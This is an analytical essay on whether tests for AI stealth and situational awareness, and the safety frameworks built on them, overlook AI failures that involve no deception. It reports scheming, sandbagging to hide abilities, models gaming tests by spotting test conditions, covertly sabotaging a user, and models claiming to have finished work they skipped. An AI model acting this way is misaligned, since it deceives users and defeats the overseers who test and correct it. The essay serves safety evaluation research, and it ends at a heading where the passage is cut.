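# Do AI failures without deception undermine warning schemes built around deception?

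## What are these warning schemes, and which failures do they leave out?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model before releasing it. In most of these tests, people or automated graders give the model tasks and conversations and judge whether its behaviour is good enough. They assume that the model is not faking good behaviour. When that assumption holds, the tests find many problems, from invented facts to broken code.

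The assumption could fail if a model has picked up a goal its developer never intended and can tell a test from real use. Its best course is then to behave well during tests, because bad behaviour would prompt the developer to retrain it. Its test record would look just like that of a model with no hidden goal, and running more tests of the same sort wouldn't help. Researchers call this behaviour strategic deception, or scheming. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective misaligned with its developer's intentions". By this definition, a model that does something unwanted by accident is not scheming, and neither is one that openly pursues the wrong goal.

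One way around the problem is to ask whether a model could deceive anyone, rather than whether it is doing so. To deceive in this way, the model has to work out what situation it is in, plan over several steps, and hide the plan from the people and software that check its work. If it can't do that, its intentions hardly matter yet, at least for this particular danger. A developer can measure these skills long before any harm appears.

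A warning scheme is a policy under which a developer tests its models for the abilities that strategic deception requires, sets a threshold in advance, and commits to further assessment or precautions for any model that reaches it.

### What the tests measure

The leading set of tests comes from Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who first circulated the work in 2025. They built sixteen tests and made them public. Five measure stealth and eleven measure situational awareness.

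Stealth here means the ability to reason about oversight and get round it. In each stealth test, the model gets a main task and an illicit side task that it has to finish without getting caught. In one test, the model works as a personal assistant, and the side task is to make the user miss an important meeting. The testers tell the model to attempt this, so the score measures competence, not whether the model would try it unprompted.

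Situational awareness is the ability to learn facts about oneself and one's surroundings and use them. These tests check whether a model understands the setting it runs in and whether it will change its own configuration when a constraint gets in the way of the task. For example, the model has to notice a cap on the length of its output and lift it without being told to.

For the stealth tests, the team also had people attempt the tasks and based the pass mark on how the top half of them performed. The researchers compared models with people because they expect companies to supervise AI roughly as they supervise employees, with code review and security monitoring. They assume these checks are usually enough to stop an employee from doing substantial sabotage, so a model under similar checks would need the stealth of a very skilled human to cause severe harm. Since the pass mark is based on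 the top half of people rather than the very best, a model should presumably start passing the tests somewhat before it becomes dangerous.

The team ran the suite on the strongest models of May 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best of them passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests, and six of those eleven were never solved by any model. The personal-assistant task has four steps. People always completed the first three, while the models almost never completed two of the four. On situational awareness, the models often failed because they missed the constraint or did not attempt the change that would have removed it. This makes the scores a little harder to interpret as pure inability, since a model that never tried gets the same mark as one that could not have succeeded.

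*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model's failure on tests of its abilities can support a claim that it is safe. The argument starts from the premise that a model needs both top human-level stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. It then adds the finding that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, and concludes that the model can't cause that harm. This makes the developer's job easier, because they only have to show that the model falls short on one ability, even if it does well on the other.

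This is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe from a given risk because it lacks an ability the risk requires. Phuong and colleagues conclude that a model that fails the tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm through scheming in real use. The claim does not cover lesser harms or harms that arise without scheming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three routes to harm: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. A model that steers a manager toward the wrong hire would be a small case of sabotaging decisions. The argument also depends on the assumption about oversight, and the researchers accept that the argument must be redone as models improve or as companies change how they supervise them.

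### From a research suite to a company threshold

Test results change nothing unless a developer has decided beforehand how to respond to them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of putting those decisions in a written policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Google DeepMind published its version, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024 and has revised it three times.

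The framework defines Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and determines the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. Several of these levels concern people who misuse a model, for instance to build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

Deception came in with the first revision. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from February of that year, the company dropped an earlier category called autonomy and moved most of its more advanced risk into a new, exploratory section on "deceptive alignment". By this it meant the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. It offered no opinion on how likely that was. The section had two levels:

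- At Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it significantly undermines human control.
- At Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, the company cannot rule this out even while it monitors the model's outputs, including any notes in which the model reasons.

For models below Level 1, the company would rely on the inability argument. For models between Levels 1 and 2, it would rely on an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It had no safeguard for models past Level 2, only research in progress.

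Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) renamed the section "Misalignment" and left the definitions of both levels unchanged. The language around them became, if anything, more tentative. The company described the section as illustrative only and included no rule in it for deciding when the risk from a model is acceptable. It still tested Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. The model solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges (the count is four in the results table but five in the text), and Google DeepMind judged that it had reached neither level.

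Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 17 April 2026. It keeps the old Level 1 almost word for word but renames it the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, and it removes Level 2. Tracked levels are a new, lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Above this one, the company now places two critical levels for models that speed up or automate AI research.

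Once a model reaches the tracked level, the company will now periodically assess the remaining risk, both from high-risk uses inside Google and from public release. If the risk from internal use is too high, it will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk from the start.

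The placement of the threshold therefore matters a lot, but the company has not defined it very precisely. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, calls the definition "notably vague" and objects that nobody outside the company can tell which test results would put a model over the threshold. It also considers this arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right.

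No version after 3.1 seems to exist. Google DeepMind's public list ended with 3.1 in late July 2026, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still assesses the new model against a tracked level for loss of control. In the report's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it cannot rule out that the model, before any safeguards, is approaching the stealth level. Gemini 3 Pro's low scores came less than a year earlier. The inability argument may soon stop working for the newest models. The researchers expected roughly this, since they regarded the argument as a strategy for the early period, with monitoring to take over afterwards.

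Other developers have dealt with deception differently. Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report rests partly on the claim that its models are weak at deception on complex tasks. This is also an inability argument, but the report separately claims that the models lack consistent dangerous goals, and Anthropic said it was not highly confident in its efforts to elicit their deception abilities. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, its policy tracked three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), but not deception.

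### Failures with no plan behind them

Between versions 2.0 and 3.1, the heading changed from "deceptive alignment" to "misalignment", a much broader term. The abilities listed under it stayed the same. They are the ones an AI system needs to scheme, and many AI failures don't involve scheming.

A chatbot tells a user that a weak business plan is brilliant, because its training rewarded answers that people liked. A coding assistant says a program works without having run it. A user asks an agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) to tidy a folder, and it deletes the only copy of an important file. These are non-strategic failures, meaning harmful or unintended behaviour that involves no plan to hide anything from overseers. None of them requires stealth, so a model that failed all sixteen tests could still do every one of them.

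The coding assistant is harder to classify. Its report is false, and the user may well feel deceived, but this does not count as scheming because the falsehood serves no plan to keep the developer from noticing or correcting a fault. The absence of such a plan can be hard to establish from the outside, since a false report reads much the same whatever produced it.

Google DeepMind deliberately leaves such failures out of its framework, which covers severe risks from highly capable models. The company assigns other risks to Google's general safety practices. Barrett and colleagues point out that the company elsewhere lists mistakes as a separate risk category, which the framework does not cover. They could not tell whether the argument built on the sixteen tests covered harm from mistakes.

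The company does look for these failures, in a separate alignment assessment in the Argon report that covers specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while missing its point), cheating and overreach. According to thezvi, the new model overreaches less, being less prone to push ahead with tasks it cannot do, and its rate of invented facts has fallen by more than two thirds. Such findings may inform the company's view of a model that has already reached the tracked level, but the level is defined only in terms of situational awareness and stealth.

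Whether that division of labour is safe depends on how much ordinary testing misses when a model isn't hiding anything. Testing might miss three kinds of failure. Some failures are rare. A model that goes wrong once in a million conversations will probably behave well in all of the few thousand that its testers read. Others are subtle, so testers see the behaviour but don't recognise it as a fault, as when they mistake flattery for politeness. Others are deployment-only failures, which are triggered by conditions that occur in real use but not in the tests. For example, if no test runs for weeks, testing would miss a fault that appears only after weeks of conversation with the same person.

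On one view, warning schemes can leave out non-strategic failures without much added risk. A model that isn't trying to hide its faults will show them in testing, so the developer can find them by ordinary means and correct them.

The other view is that failures that are rare, hard to recognise or confined to real use get past ordinary testing without any deception, and that a model can stay below the threshold, pass its tests and still be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues write that mundane unreliability, as opposed to misalignment, could cause severe harm, which is a premise of this view.

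## What does it show when a model stays below the threshold?

A score below the threshold on the stealth and situational awareness tests can support the narrow claim that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm through strategic deception, or the much broader claim that it is unlikely to cause serious harm through misaligned behaviour of any kind. It's easy to slide from the first claim to the second, because both start from the same test scores and both make the model seem safe to release.

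### What each claim needs

The narrow claim rests on the inability argument that Phuong and colleagues built on their tests, which in brief runs:

1. Under ordinary oversight, severe harm by scheming takes both basic situational awareness and top human stealth (roughly the 95th percentile of people).
2. This model lacks at least one of those abilities.
3. Therefore this model is unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming.

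The broad claim takes that conclusion and adds a premise of its own:

1. This model is unlikely to cause serious harm by scheming.
2. Misaligned behaviour without scheming is unlikely to cause serious harm either, because people notice it and correct it in time.
3. Therefore this model is unlikely to cause serious harm through misaligned behaviour of any kind.

The sixteen tests give evidence for the first premise of the broad argument and none for the second.

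A formula from the research literature makes the gap easy to see. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketch how a developer could write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They split the risk from scheming into three factors (the upright bar means "given that"):

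P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

An inability argument lowers the first factor towards zero, and so lowers the product too. But the product doesn't include the risk from careless mistakes, such as a model deleting the wrong folder. That risk is a separate term in the total and needs its own estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm by scheming and a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing it in other ways. A perfect proof that the model can't scheme would reduce the total from about 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

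So a non-strategic failure can be a counterexample to the broad claim, but not the narrow one, and only if it could cause serious harm. If an agent carelessly wipes a hospital's records and then truthfully reports what it did, that is evidence only against the broad claim. A chatbot overpraising a poem is evidence against neither. Even the hospital case would not strictly refute a claim that such harm is "unlikely", though it would refute the view that such harm requires scheming.

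Much then depends on what counts as serious harm, and the sources are vague about it. Barrett and colleagues found no definition of severe harm in the paper that presents the sixteen tests. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and has left society to judge which harms qualify. The reviewers defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The broad claim is much easier to defend if only harms that large count as serious.

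An accident can clear even that bar. Barrett and colleagues describe the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. They also describe a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, which is below their own $1 billion line. Neither incident involved an AI model or required anyone to hide a plan.

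The reviewers use these cases against the narrow argument because, in each, ordinary controls let through a single change that did enormous damage. If an honest mistake can get past those controls, then perhaps a deliberate one disguised as a mistake can too, and the saboteur would need much less than top human stealth. This gives some reason to doubt the first premise of the narrow argument. The natural reply from the other side is that this point should not be given too much weight, because an honest error slips through by luck, as one of a huge number of changes, whereas a saboteur has to find a change that will slip through. The accidents do show that the oversight assumed in the argument sometimes fails.

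### What version 3.1 claims below the threshold

Google DeepMind's own policy has language that fits both claims. The passage closest to the broad claim is the rule for accepting risk, in section 1.3.5 of version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework. Under this rule, Google DeepMind accepts any model that reaches none of the framework's levels, because it "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to scenarios of significant or severe risk. Nothing in that sentence limits the rule to scheming. Section 3.2 goes a little further and describes the stealth threshold as a level "above which misalignment risks may begin to arise", which suggests that those risks are negligible below it. The glossary also defines the whole area partly by models' misaligned propensities (what they tend to do, rather than what they can do) and never mentions deception.

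Other passages support a narrower reading. Google states in section 1.1 that its other safety practices deal with the risks outside the framework. A footnote limits the part on misalignment to "specific scenarios" in which misalignment could cause significant or severe harm. Google explains in section 1.3.1 that it first identifies areas of risk and then develops scenarios for each, so the "scenarios" in the acceptance rule are most naturally the ones on its own list. It also allows in section 1.3.3 that considerations outside the framework may call for stricter safeguards than the framework requires. A model could therefore stay below every threshold and still fail some other check at Google.

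The document as a whole supports the narrow reading better, but its verdict is broader than its reasoning. A model below every level counts as acceptable "for further development and deployment", not just acceptable with respect to scheming. This does no harm if the other practices catch the other failures well. However, the framework mentions those practices only in general terms, so a reader can't tell from it whether anyone checks, for instance, how often an agent deletes things it should have kept.

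Google DeepMind uses ability tests alone to decide whether the risk from a model below the stealth threshold is acceptable. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company may weigh the model's propensities, its own defences against the model, and the frequency and severity of related incidents. The company does consider propensities when it decides which kinds of risk to worry about in general, but its acceptance rule for models below the threshold doesn't include them.

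A smaller gap is that the framework provides no early alert for tracked levels, which now include stealth. For critical levels, the company sets alert thresholds slightly early, in case a model reaches the level between assessments. The company does plan to use its tests to judge how close a model is to a tracked level, but any built-in safety margin has to come from the tests' pass marks.

### Recent Gemini models

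Until the autumn of 2026, the published results for Gemini models were mostly reassuring. Gemini 3 Pro solved few of the challenges in November 2025. Google DeepMind reported no consistent improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored higher on many of them. The testers allowed 50 attempts and used an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which they considered close enough to the final one.

Google DeepMind inferred some of its next results from those of earlier models. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model card (the summary that a developer publishes with a model) from May, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached no critical level. The company judged 3.5 Flash unlikely to reach one either, because it found no meaningful new abilities in the relevant areas. The card covers only critical levels, although version 3.1 of the company's safety framework had moved stealth to the tracked tier a month earlier.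 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September, covers both. The company had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash under version 3.1 of the framework and found that it reached no tracked or critical level. It then compared 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash and drew the same conclusion.

By contrast, the company couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the stealth level (see the previous section).

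The dispute between the narrow and broad claims matters somewhat less for a model at or near the threshold, since the company will examine propensities and safeguards anyway. It matters most for models below the threshold, such as 3.8 Flash, which Google DeepMind distributes through the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and its developer tools, and recommends for agents that do real work. If the broad claim is false, the harm could come from widely used models like this one, which, under the framework, the company need not examine further for misalignment.

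The company still runs ordinary safety tests on models below the threshold. The 3.8 Flash card lists automated results for harmful content, tone and unjustified refusals, and records that safety in languages other than English got worse by 5.4 percentage points. Reviewers then read the flagged answers and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. But the listed results are about what the model writes, and have little bearing on what it might do to someone's files.

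A low score can change how evaluators interpret other evidence, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Experts at Google DeepMind reviewed the finding and accepted that rare deceptive behaviour could occur when people use the model as an agent, and could affect them. But they thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

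The reply that the model is bad at stealth is consistent as a defence of the narrow claim. A model that deceives clumsily is less dangerous than one that deceives well, and the company did publish the finding. The same reply would be a poor defence of the broad claim. If the outside testers had found that the model tends to delete data without checking for a backup, its lack of stealth would be irrelevant, because deleting data requires no stealth.

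### Do low scores predict that a model can't scheme?

The second premise of the narrow argument is that the model lacks one of the abilities, but a developer observes only a failed test and has to infer the missing ability from it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, tried to check this kind of inference in its July 2025 research note, *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*. The note compares Apollo's earlier tests with its later ones.

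In May 2024, Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o with tests of two "precursor" skills that it believed a model would need before it could scheme: reasoning about itself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In December 2024, it released a second suite that tested for scheming directly. In those tests, a model has a goal, discovers that its developers or users want something else, and may or may not use deception to pursue its own goal. If the early tests were a useful warning, a model that lacked the precursor skills should also have failed to scheme in the later tests.

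Each test has an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differ in how many hints the model gets. In one precursor test, the model has to send an email containing a certain rude word, but a filter scrambles the word. The easy version explains the filter and gives the location of the list of blocked words. The medium version advises the model to try printing the phrase and see what happens. The hard version gives no hint, so the model has to notice by itself that something is altering its output. In the scheming tests, even the hard versions instruct the model to achieve its goal at all cost. The easy version of one scheming test suggests that the model copy itself to another computer.

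Apollo Research ran 22 models 100 times on each evaluation and compared the scores with an index of general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests, though the second figure was not statistically significant. Squaring these correlations shows that general capability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the precursor scores and a sixth of the variation in the scheming scores. The scheming scores also depended on something else, and the researchers suspect that part of it was whether a model was inclined to scheme.

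The researchers then looked for a usable warning rule, ideally one such as "no model averaging only 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on the scheming tests." They tried a hundred pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few schemers, but often because the scheming threshold was so high, at 0.85 for example, that the rule was almost uninformative. Many of the more useful pairs let through models that then scored above the scheming threshold. Precursor scores were also poor linear predictors of scheming scores, and the researchers point out that a real forecaster would do worse without their hindsight.

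The easy versions of the precursor tests had some predictive value. The hard versions were uninformative or misleading, because even very capable models often scored zero on them while doing better on the scheming tests. An alarm based on the hard versions would not have gone off. The researchers attribute this to the tests' design, since passing a hard one often depended on a single odd insight, such as suspecting a filter, which a model can easily miss without lacking any deeper ability.

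The researchers concluded that this level of reliability was clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions. They also asked readers not to draw broad conclusions from their note, because it is less rigorous than their published papers, both suites were small and had flaws, and other precursor tests may work better. They advised measuring the ability of interest directly wherever possible, and building a precursor test only after attempting that.

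This probably counts quite a lot against the Google DeepMind tests of situational awareness. The email filter is very similar to the output cap in the previous section, so if one kind of test produces misleading zeros, the other may too. The stealth tests are closer to what Apollo Research recommends, since the tester tells the model exactly what to do behind the user's back and then sees whether it can. The narrow argument needs only one of the two abilities to be missing, so the stealth results could in principle be enough to support it.

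The back-test's target, a high score on the scheming suite, is also modest. Such a score means that a model behaved deceptively in a staged setting after a strong push, not that it could have caused severe harm. A high-scoring model that the precursor tests missed counts against the tests as an alarm, but it isn't yet a counterexample to the narrow claim.

### What else the inability argument assumes

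Even with better tests, failing them would prove little without some further assumptions. Balesni and colleagues list four that apply to any inability argument based on tests:

- The developer has thought of every ability that could let the model cause harm in the setting.
- The tests cover all of those abilities, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tasks are realistic enough that performance in them predicts performance in real use.
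- The testers have brought out something close to the model's full ability, and the model is not underperforming on purpose (which researchers call sandbagging).

For scheming, Balesni and colleagues add a fifth assumption, that a model unable to reason its way to scheming won't cause the feared outcomes. That assumption could fail if a malicious person trained a model to slip vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, because the model would then carry out a plan it couldn't have devised. They don't count that as scheming, but they think a thorough safety case should deal with it, for instance by showing that nobody has tampered with the training data.

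Barrett and colleagues found the evidence weakest for the third assumption, realism. They asked how much more likely the test results would be if the safety claim were true than if it were false. On this basis, the stealth results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human stealth on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached much the same conclusion about situational awareness. Support for the claims about real use was weaker partly because a deployed system may have tools, memory and accumulated context that the tested one did not.

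These were qualitative judgements, and the two reviewers who made them found the exercise more useful than its results. The review team also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to guard against confirmation bias, and held the argument to the standards of industries such as aviation. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had ever used the argument to decide on a release. Still, "weak support" expresses far less confidence than "almost certainly incapable", the phrase Phuong and colleagues use in their summary.

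The fourth assumption creates a particular problem for tests of stealth and situational awareness. Developers can often address the worry about sandbagging by arguing that the model isn't able to do it. But to sandbag, a model has to recognise a test and hide what it is doing, and those are roughly the abilities these tests measure. Balesni and colleagues note that developers can't use that argument here, because it would assume the result of the test.

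They suggest other ways to deal with the problem. One is to train the model on examples of excellent performance on very similar tasks, which should make it hard for the model to feign incompetence. This assumes that the model can't resist the training and that the examples show the approach that suits it best. Another is to track scores from one model to the next. If more capable models usually do better on a dangerous task, a sudden drop or a plateau is a reason to investigate.

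Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessors at machine-learning research tasks but scored far below them on one stealth challenge. The drop isn't by itself evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because chance or differences in how the models approach a task could also explain it. Google DeepMind looked for sandbagging with automated checks and by having people read transcripts. It found some signs that the model knew it was in an artificial environment, but no case of sandbagging.

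Reading transcripts works only if the model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning. Encouragingly, Google DeepMind rated 99.98 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85 per cent as informative about the answer. Outside testers also gathered some direct evidence, of the sort Apollo Research recommends, by testing whether the model could sabotage AI research. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models but unable to succeed consistently at complex, multi-step sabotage. More than one kind of evidence therefore reasonably supports the narrow claim for Gemini 3 Pro, but not the near-certainty with which it is stated. A model that can scheme without writing down its reasoning would need a different check, because its transcripts could look just as clean.

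## Why expect failures without deception to show up in ordinary tests?

The second premise of the broad claim is that when a model misbehaves without scheming, people notice and correct it in time. A good argument for this premise begins with how a language model works.

A model's answer depends only on its input, meaning the instructions, conversation and files it receives, and on some randomness in how it picks its words. It can tell a tester from a customer only through that input. Each input therefore carries a fixed chance that the model will show a given behaviour in a single answer, called the elicitation probability of that behaviour. If an assistant deletes the wrong file in 2 out of every 100 attempts at a certain clean-up job, it will do so at the same rate in a laboratory and in an office, given the same input.

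A schemer would also behave the same way in a test and a real task if the two matched in every detail, because it would have no way to tell them apart. But tests rarely match real tasks that well, and a schemer looks for signs that it is being tested. The essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* repeats an extreme example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model assumes that it is in a test until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is yet close to factoring it. Testers can't produce those factors, so they would never see the model misbehave.

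A model with no plan has no reason to look for clues of this kind. A made-up company name in a test might still change its behaviour slightly, but not because the model is trying to look good. The case for relying on ordinary tests therefore runs:

1. A model that hides nothing behaves the same on the same input, whether or not the input is part of a test, and it doesn't hunt for differences between tests and real use.
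2. Its failure rate in tests therefore carries over to real use, as long as the inputs are alike.
3. So with enough well-chosen tests, a developer will see the failures that matter and can correct them before release.

A simple sum shows why the choice of tests matters:

failure rate in use = the sum, over all kinds of input, of (share of real use) × (chance of failure on that kind)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 50 requests to an office assistant is a folder clean-up, and that in 2% of clean-ups the assistant deletes something it should have kept. If it makes no such mistake elsewhere, it does this once in 2,500 requests. A tester who picks 500 requests at random from real use will probably see no wrong deletions, but one who runs 500 clean-ups should see about ten and can then work out the overall rate. This calculation doesn't work for a schemer, because its failure rate on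 tests can't be used to estimate its failure rate on similar requests from customers.

A developer who relies on this argument needs some reason beyond the test results to think the model isn't gaming the tests. *When can we trust model evaluations?* treats this as a general condition for trusting tests that only observe a model's behaviour. A warning scheme can supply that reason. If the ability tests show that a model couldn't fake its results on ordinary tests, the developer can trust those results and use them to find other failures. On this view, it is sensible to leave non-strategic failures out of the scheme because ordinary tests should find them.

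However, the essay's condition is stricter than Google DeepMind's threshold. The essay warns that any situational awareness could lead a model to game its tests, whereas a model can stay below the threshold just because it is poor at stealth. Poor stealth may not prevent such gaming, because a model that recognises a test only has to do the task properly, which is easier than sabotaging code without a reviewer noticing. A score below the threshold therefore gives ordinary testing some support, though less than the division of labour seems to need.

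### Models that give themselves away

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the fullest account of why schemers, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later, are harder to catch than other misaligned models. Carlsmith found it disturbingly plausible that AI systems will scheme in this way. He put the chance at about 25% for a model that is somewhat above human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

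He compares schemers with models that seek reward within an episode. Reward is the score that training gives a model, and an episode is roughly the stretch of work over which training pushes the model to do well, such as one task. A reward-seeker can be badly misaligned, and might seize control of the scoring process if it got the chance. But because it seeks reward only within the current episode, testers can get it to show what it would do by setting up tests where bad behaviour earns reward.

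Carlsmith calls this an honest test. For example, testers give a model that understands its situation control over every part of the process that assigns its reward, and they watch whether it bypasses the usual process and awards itself the maximum. They don't need to lie to the model, as they might in a trap that fools it into thinking that now is a good time to escape. A sufficiently advanced model may see through a trap, but an honest test contains no deception for it to detect, because revealing its aims really is its best option.

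The same offer works much less well on a schemer. Testers don't know what it wants, so they don't know what to offer. They could let it use a secure computing cluster however it likes, but its goal may be something that computing there can't achieve. Even if it finds the offer attractive, it may expect to gain far more by waiting until it can escape, which isn't a consideration for a reward-seeker.

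Carlsmith extends the point from motives to abilities. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can hack a certain computer, so they ask it to make a blue banana appear on that computer's screen. Even if they don't know how to do this themselves, they can see whether the banana appears and reward the model accordingly. A reward-seeker would lose reward by holding back, while a schemer may accept a lower score to hide the ability. If Carlsmith is right, developers can trust ability tests more when a model isn't scheming, because they have less reason to worry about sandbagging.

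Models that don't game their training at all should be even easier to catch. Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains a model to help with science and worries that it has learned to follow its curiosity within each episode, even at the cost of honesty or safety. The developer can test the model by giving it a chance to satisfy its curiosity dishonestly. If it has learned this, it will take the opportunity even if it knows that it will score badly and that training will change it, because it cares only about the present episode. A model with longer-term goals might also reveal them if it hasn't adopted the strategy of hiding them.

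A second reason to expect early signs from models with short horizons is that their misbehaviour has to bring reward soon, so people have a better chance of seeing it soon. If seizing power would take at least six months, a reward-seeker whose episodes are shorter than that has no reason to work towards it. Carlsmith notes that this reassurance weakens as episodes get longer, and developers want models that can carry out long tasks. On a long enough task, a model that cares only about the episode may still hide its aims, because the people watching could shut it down partway through.

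Carlsmith also acknowledges that testing has limits. Developers have to work out which tests to run and be willing to pay for them, and covering enough situations may be difficult and expensive. They only have to show that a model would behave well on the inputs it will actually receive, not on every conceivable input. Even so, a model that never gamed its tests might go wrong later, when it meets unfamiliar conditions, gains new options or starts to reflect on its goals. Such models worry Carlsmith less than schemers do, mainly because they aren't working against the tests in the meantime.

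Carlsmith's main concern is AI that seeks power, and his argument applies only partly to carelessness. An honest test works by offering a model something it is motivated to get. An agent that deletes a folder because it misread the folder's name has no such motive for testers to appeal to. It won't conceal the tendency, but testers won't see it until they give the agent a folder with a confusing name, so tests for mistakes depend on finding the inputs that cause them.

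Experience with recent models gives his account some support. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a first-hand report from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. Its author had worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked to reproduce a published study and try some variations, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so. The author attributes this to a jumble of habits that training rewarded because graders couldn't easily check the work, and suspects there is no coherent hidden goal behind it.

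The author noticed these faults during ordinary work, without special tools. When asked directly whether it completed all the instructions, such a model typically admits at once that it didn't, though the user has to think to ask. A model carrying out a plan to conceal the gap would presumably lie. This isn't quite an honest test, since nobody offers the model anything, but the result is about what one would expect from Carlsmith's argument. The evidence is one user's impressions of agents working alone for long periods on unusually hard tasks, so it can't show how often the faults occur in general.

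### Easy to notice, harder to get rid of

In 2024, a commenter on an AI safety forum argued that misalignment problems other than scheming are fairly easy to notice, study and measure. The commenter thought this was most true of common problems and accepted that rare ones are harder, but argued that even rare, high-stakes failures should be reasonably practical to study.

The commenter also expected people to notice most serious problems of this sort without looking very hard, but still preferred purpose-built test environments to waiting. Such environments help testers spot subtle faults and check whether a countermeasure has removed a fault or only made it harder to see.

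That last worry is justified, because the easiest fix may be only a patch. Suppose a model takes harmful actions that people discover only much later, and the developer trains it not to take them. The model might learn to avoid the harm. It might instead learn to be more patient and avoid getting caught, which would turn a visible problem into something closer to scheming. Carlsmith similarly warns that if a developer simply trains out whatever behavior honest tests reveal, the result may be a model that tampers with its reward only when nobody is likely to find out. Developers therefore need to keep some tests out of training.

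The commenter still took these problems seriously. People fail to solve plenty of problems that are well understood and easy to study. The commenter judged non-scheming misalignment more likely than scheming but easier to deal with. On balance, the commenter attributed to it about half of the existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) from misalignment, and thought it should probably receive about half of the effort. This was one person's rough judgement, made without a calculation, but it shows that someone can think these failures are easy to notice and still consider them very dangerous. Leaving them out of a warning scheme would then be reasonable only if somebody else is working on them seriously.

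Another participant replied that noticing these failures doesn't get rid of them, and that if they keep happening, people will eventually miss some. To illustrate with invented numbers, if people catch each serious failure in time with 99% probability, and the failures are independent, the chance of missing at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The first commenter agreed that being easy to notice doesn't make failures easy to eliminate, and added a sentence to clarify this. They may still have differed over how seriously to take the failures that remain.

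A defender of ordinary testing can answer that the early slips will probably be small. If a model has no plan, its failures aren't timed for when it can do great damage, so people should see minor harm well before a catastrophe as companies release more capable models step by step. This seems right for tendencies that get worse gradually, but it is less reassuring where a single slip can do great damage from the start, as with the Knight Capital software release in the previous section.

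The first commenter also claimed in the same discussion that the main way to rule out scheming is to show that a model can't do much goal-directed reasoning out of its overseers' sight. In the commenter's view, most other serious misalignment probably needs substantial hidden reasoning too. If so, evidence that a model can't reason in hidden ways would be evidence against much more than scheming. This would help the warning schemes more than the commenter's other claim, because it would reduce the gap between the narrow claim and the broad one.

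How much of the gap would close depends on which failures count as serious. Hidden reasoning may well be necessary for a model to take control of a company's computers against its developer's wishes, whatever its motive, but an agent could wipe a hospital's records by accident without it. The claim also concerns a somewhat different ability from the ones that Google DeepMind tests. A model that can reason without writing its reasoning down may still fail a stealth test because it plans badly or doesn't know how the monitoring works. A scheme could therefore rely on this argument only if it measured hidden reasoning fairly directly.

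### The model that OpenAI held back

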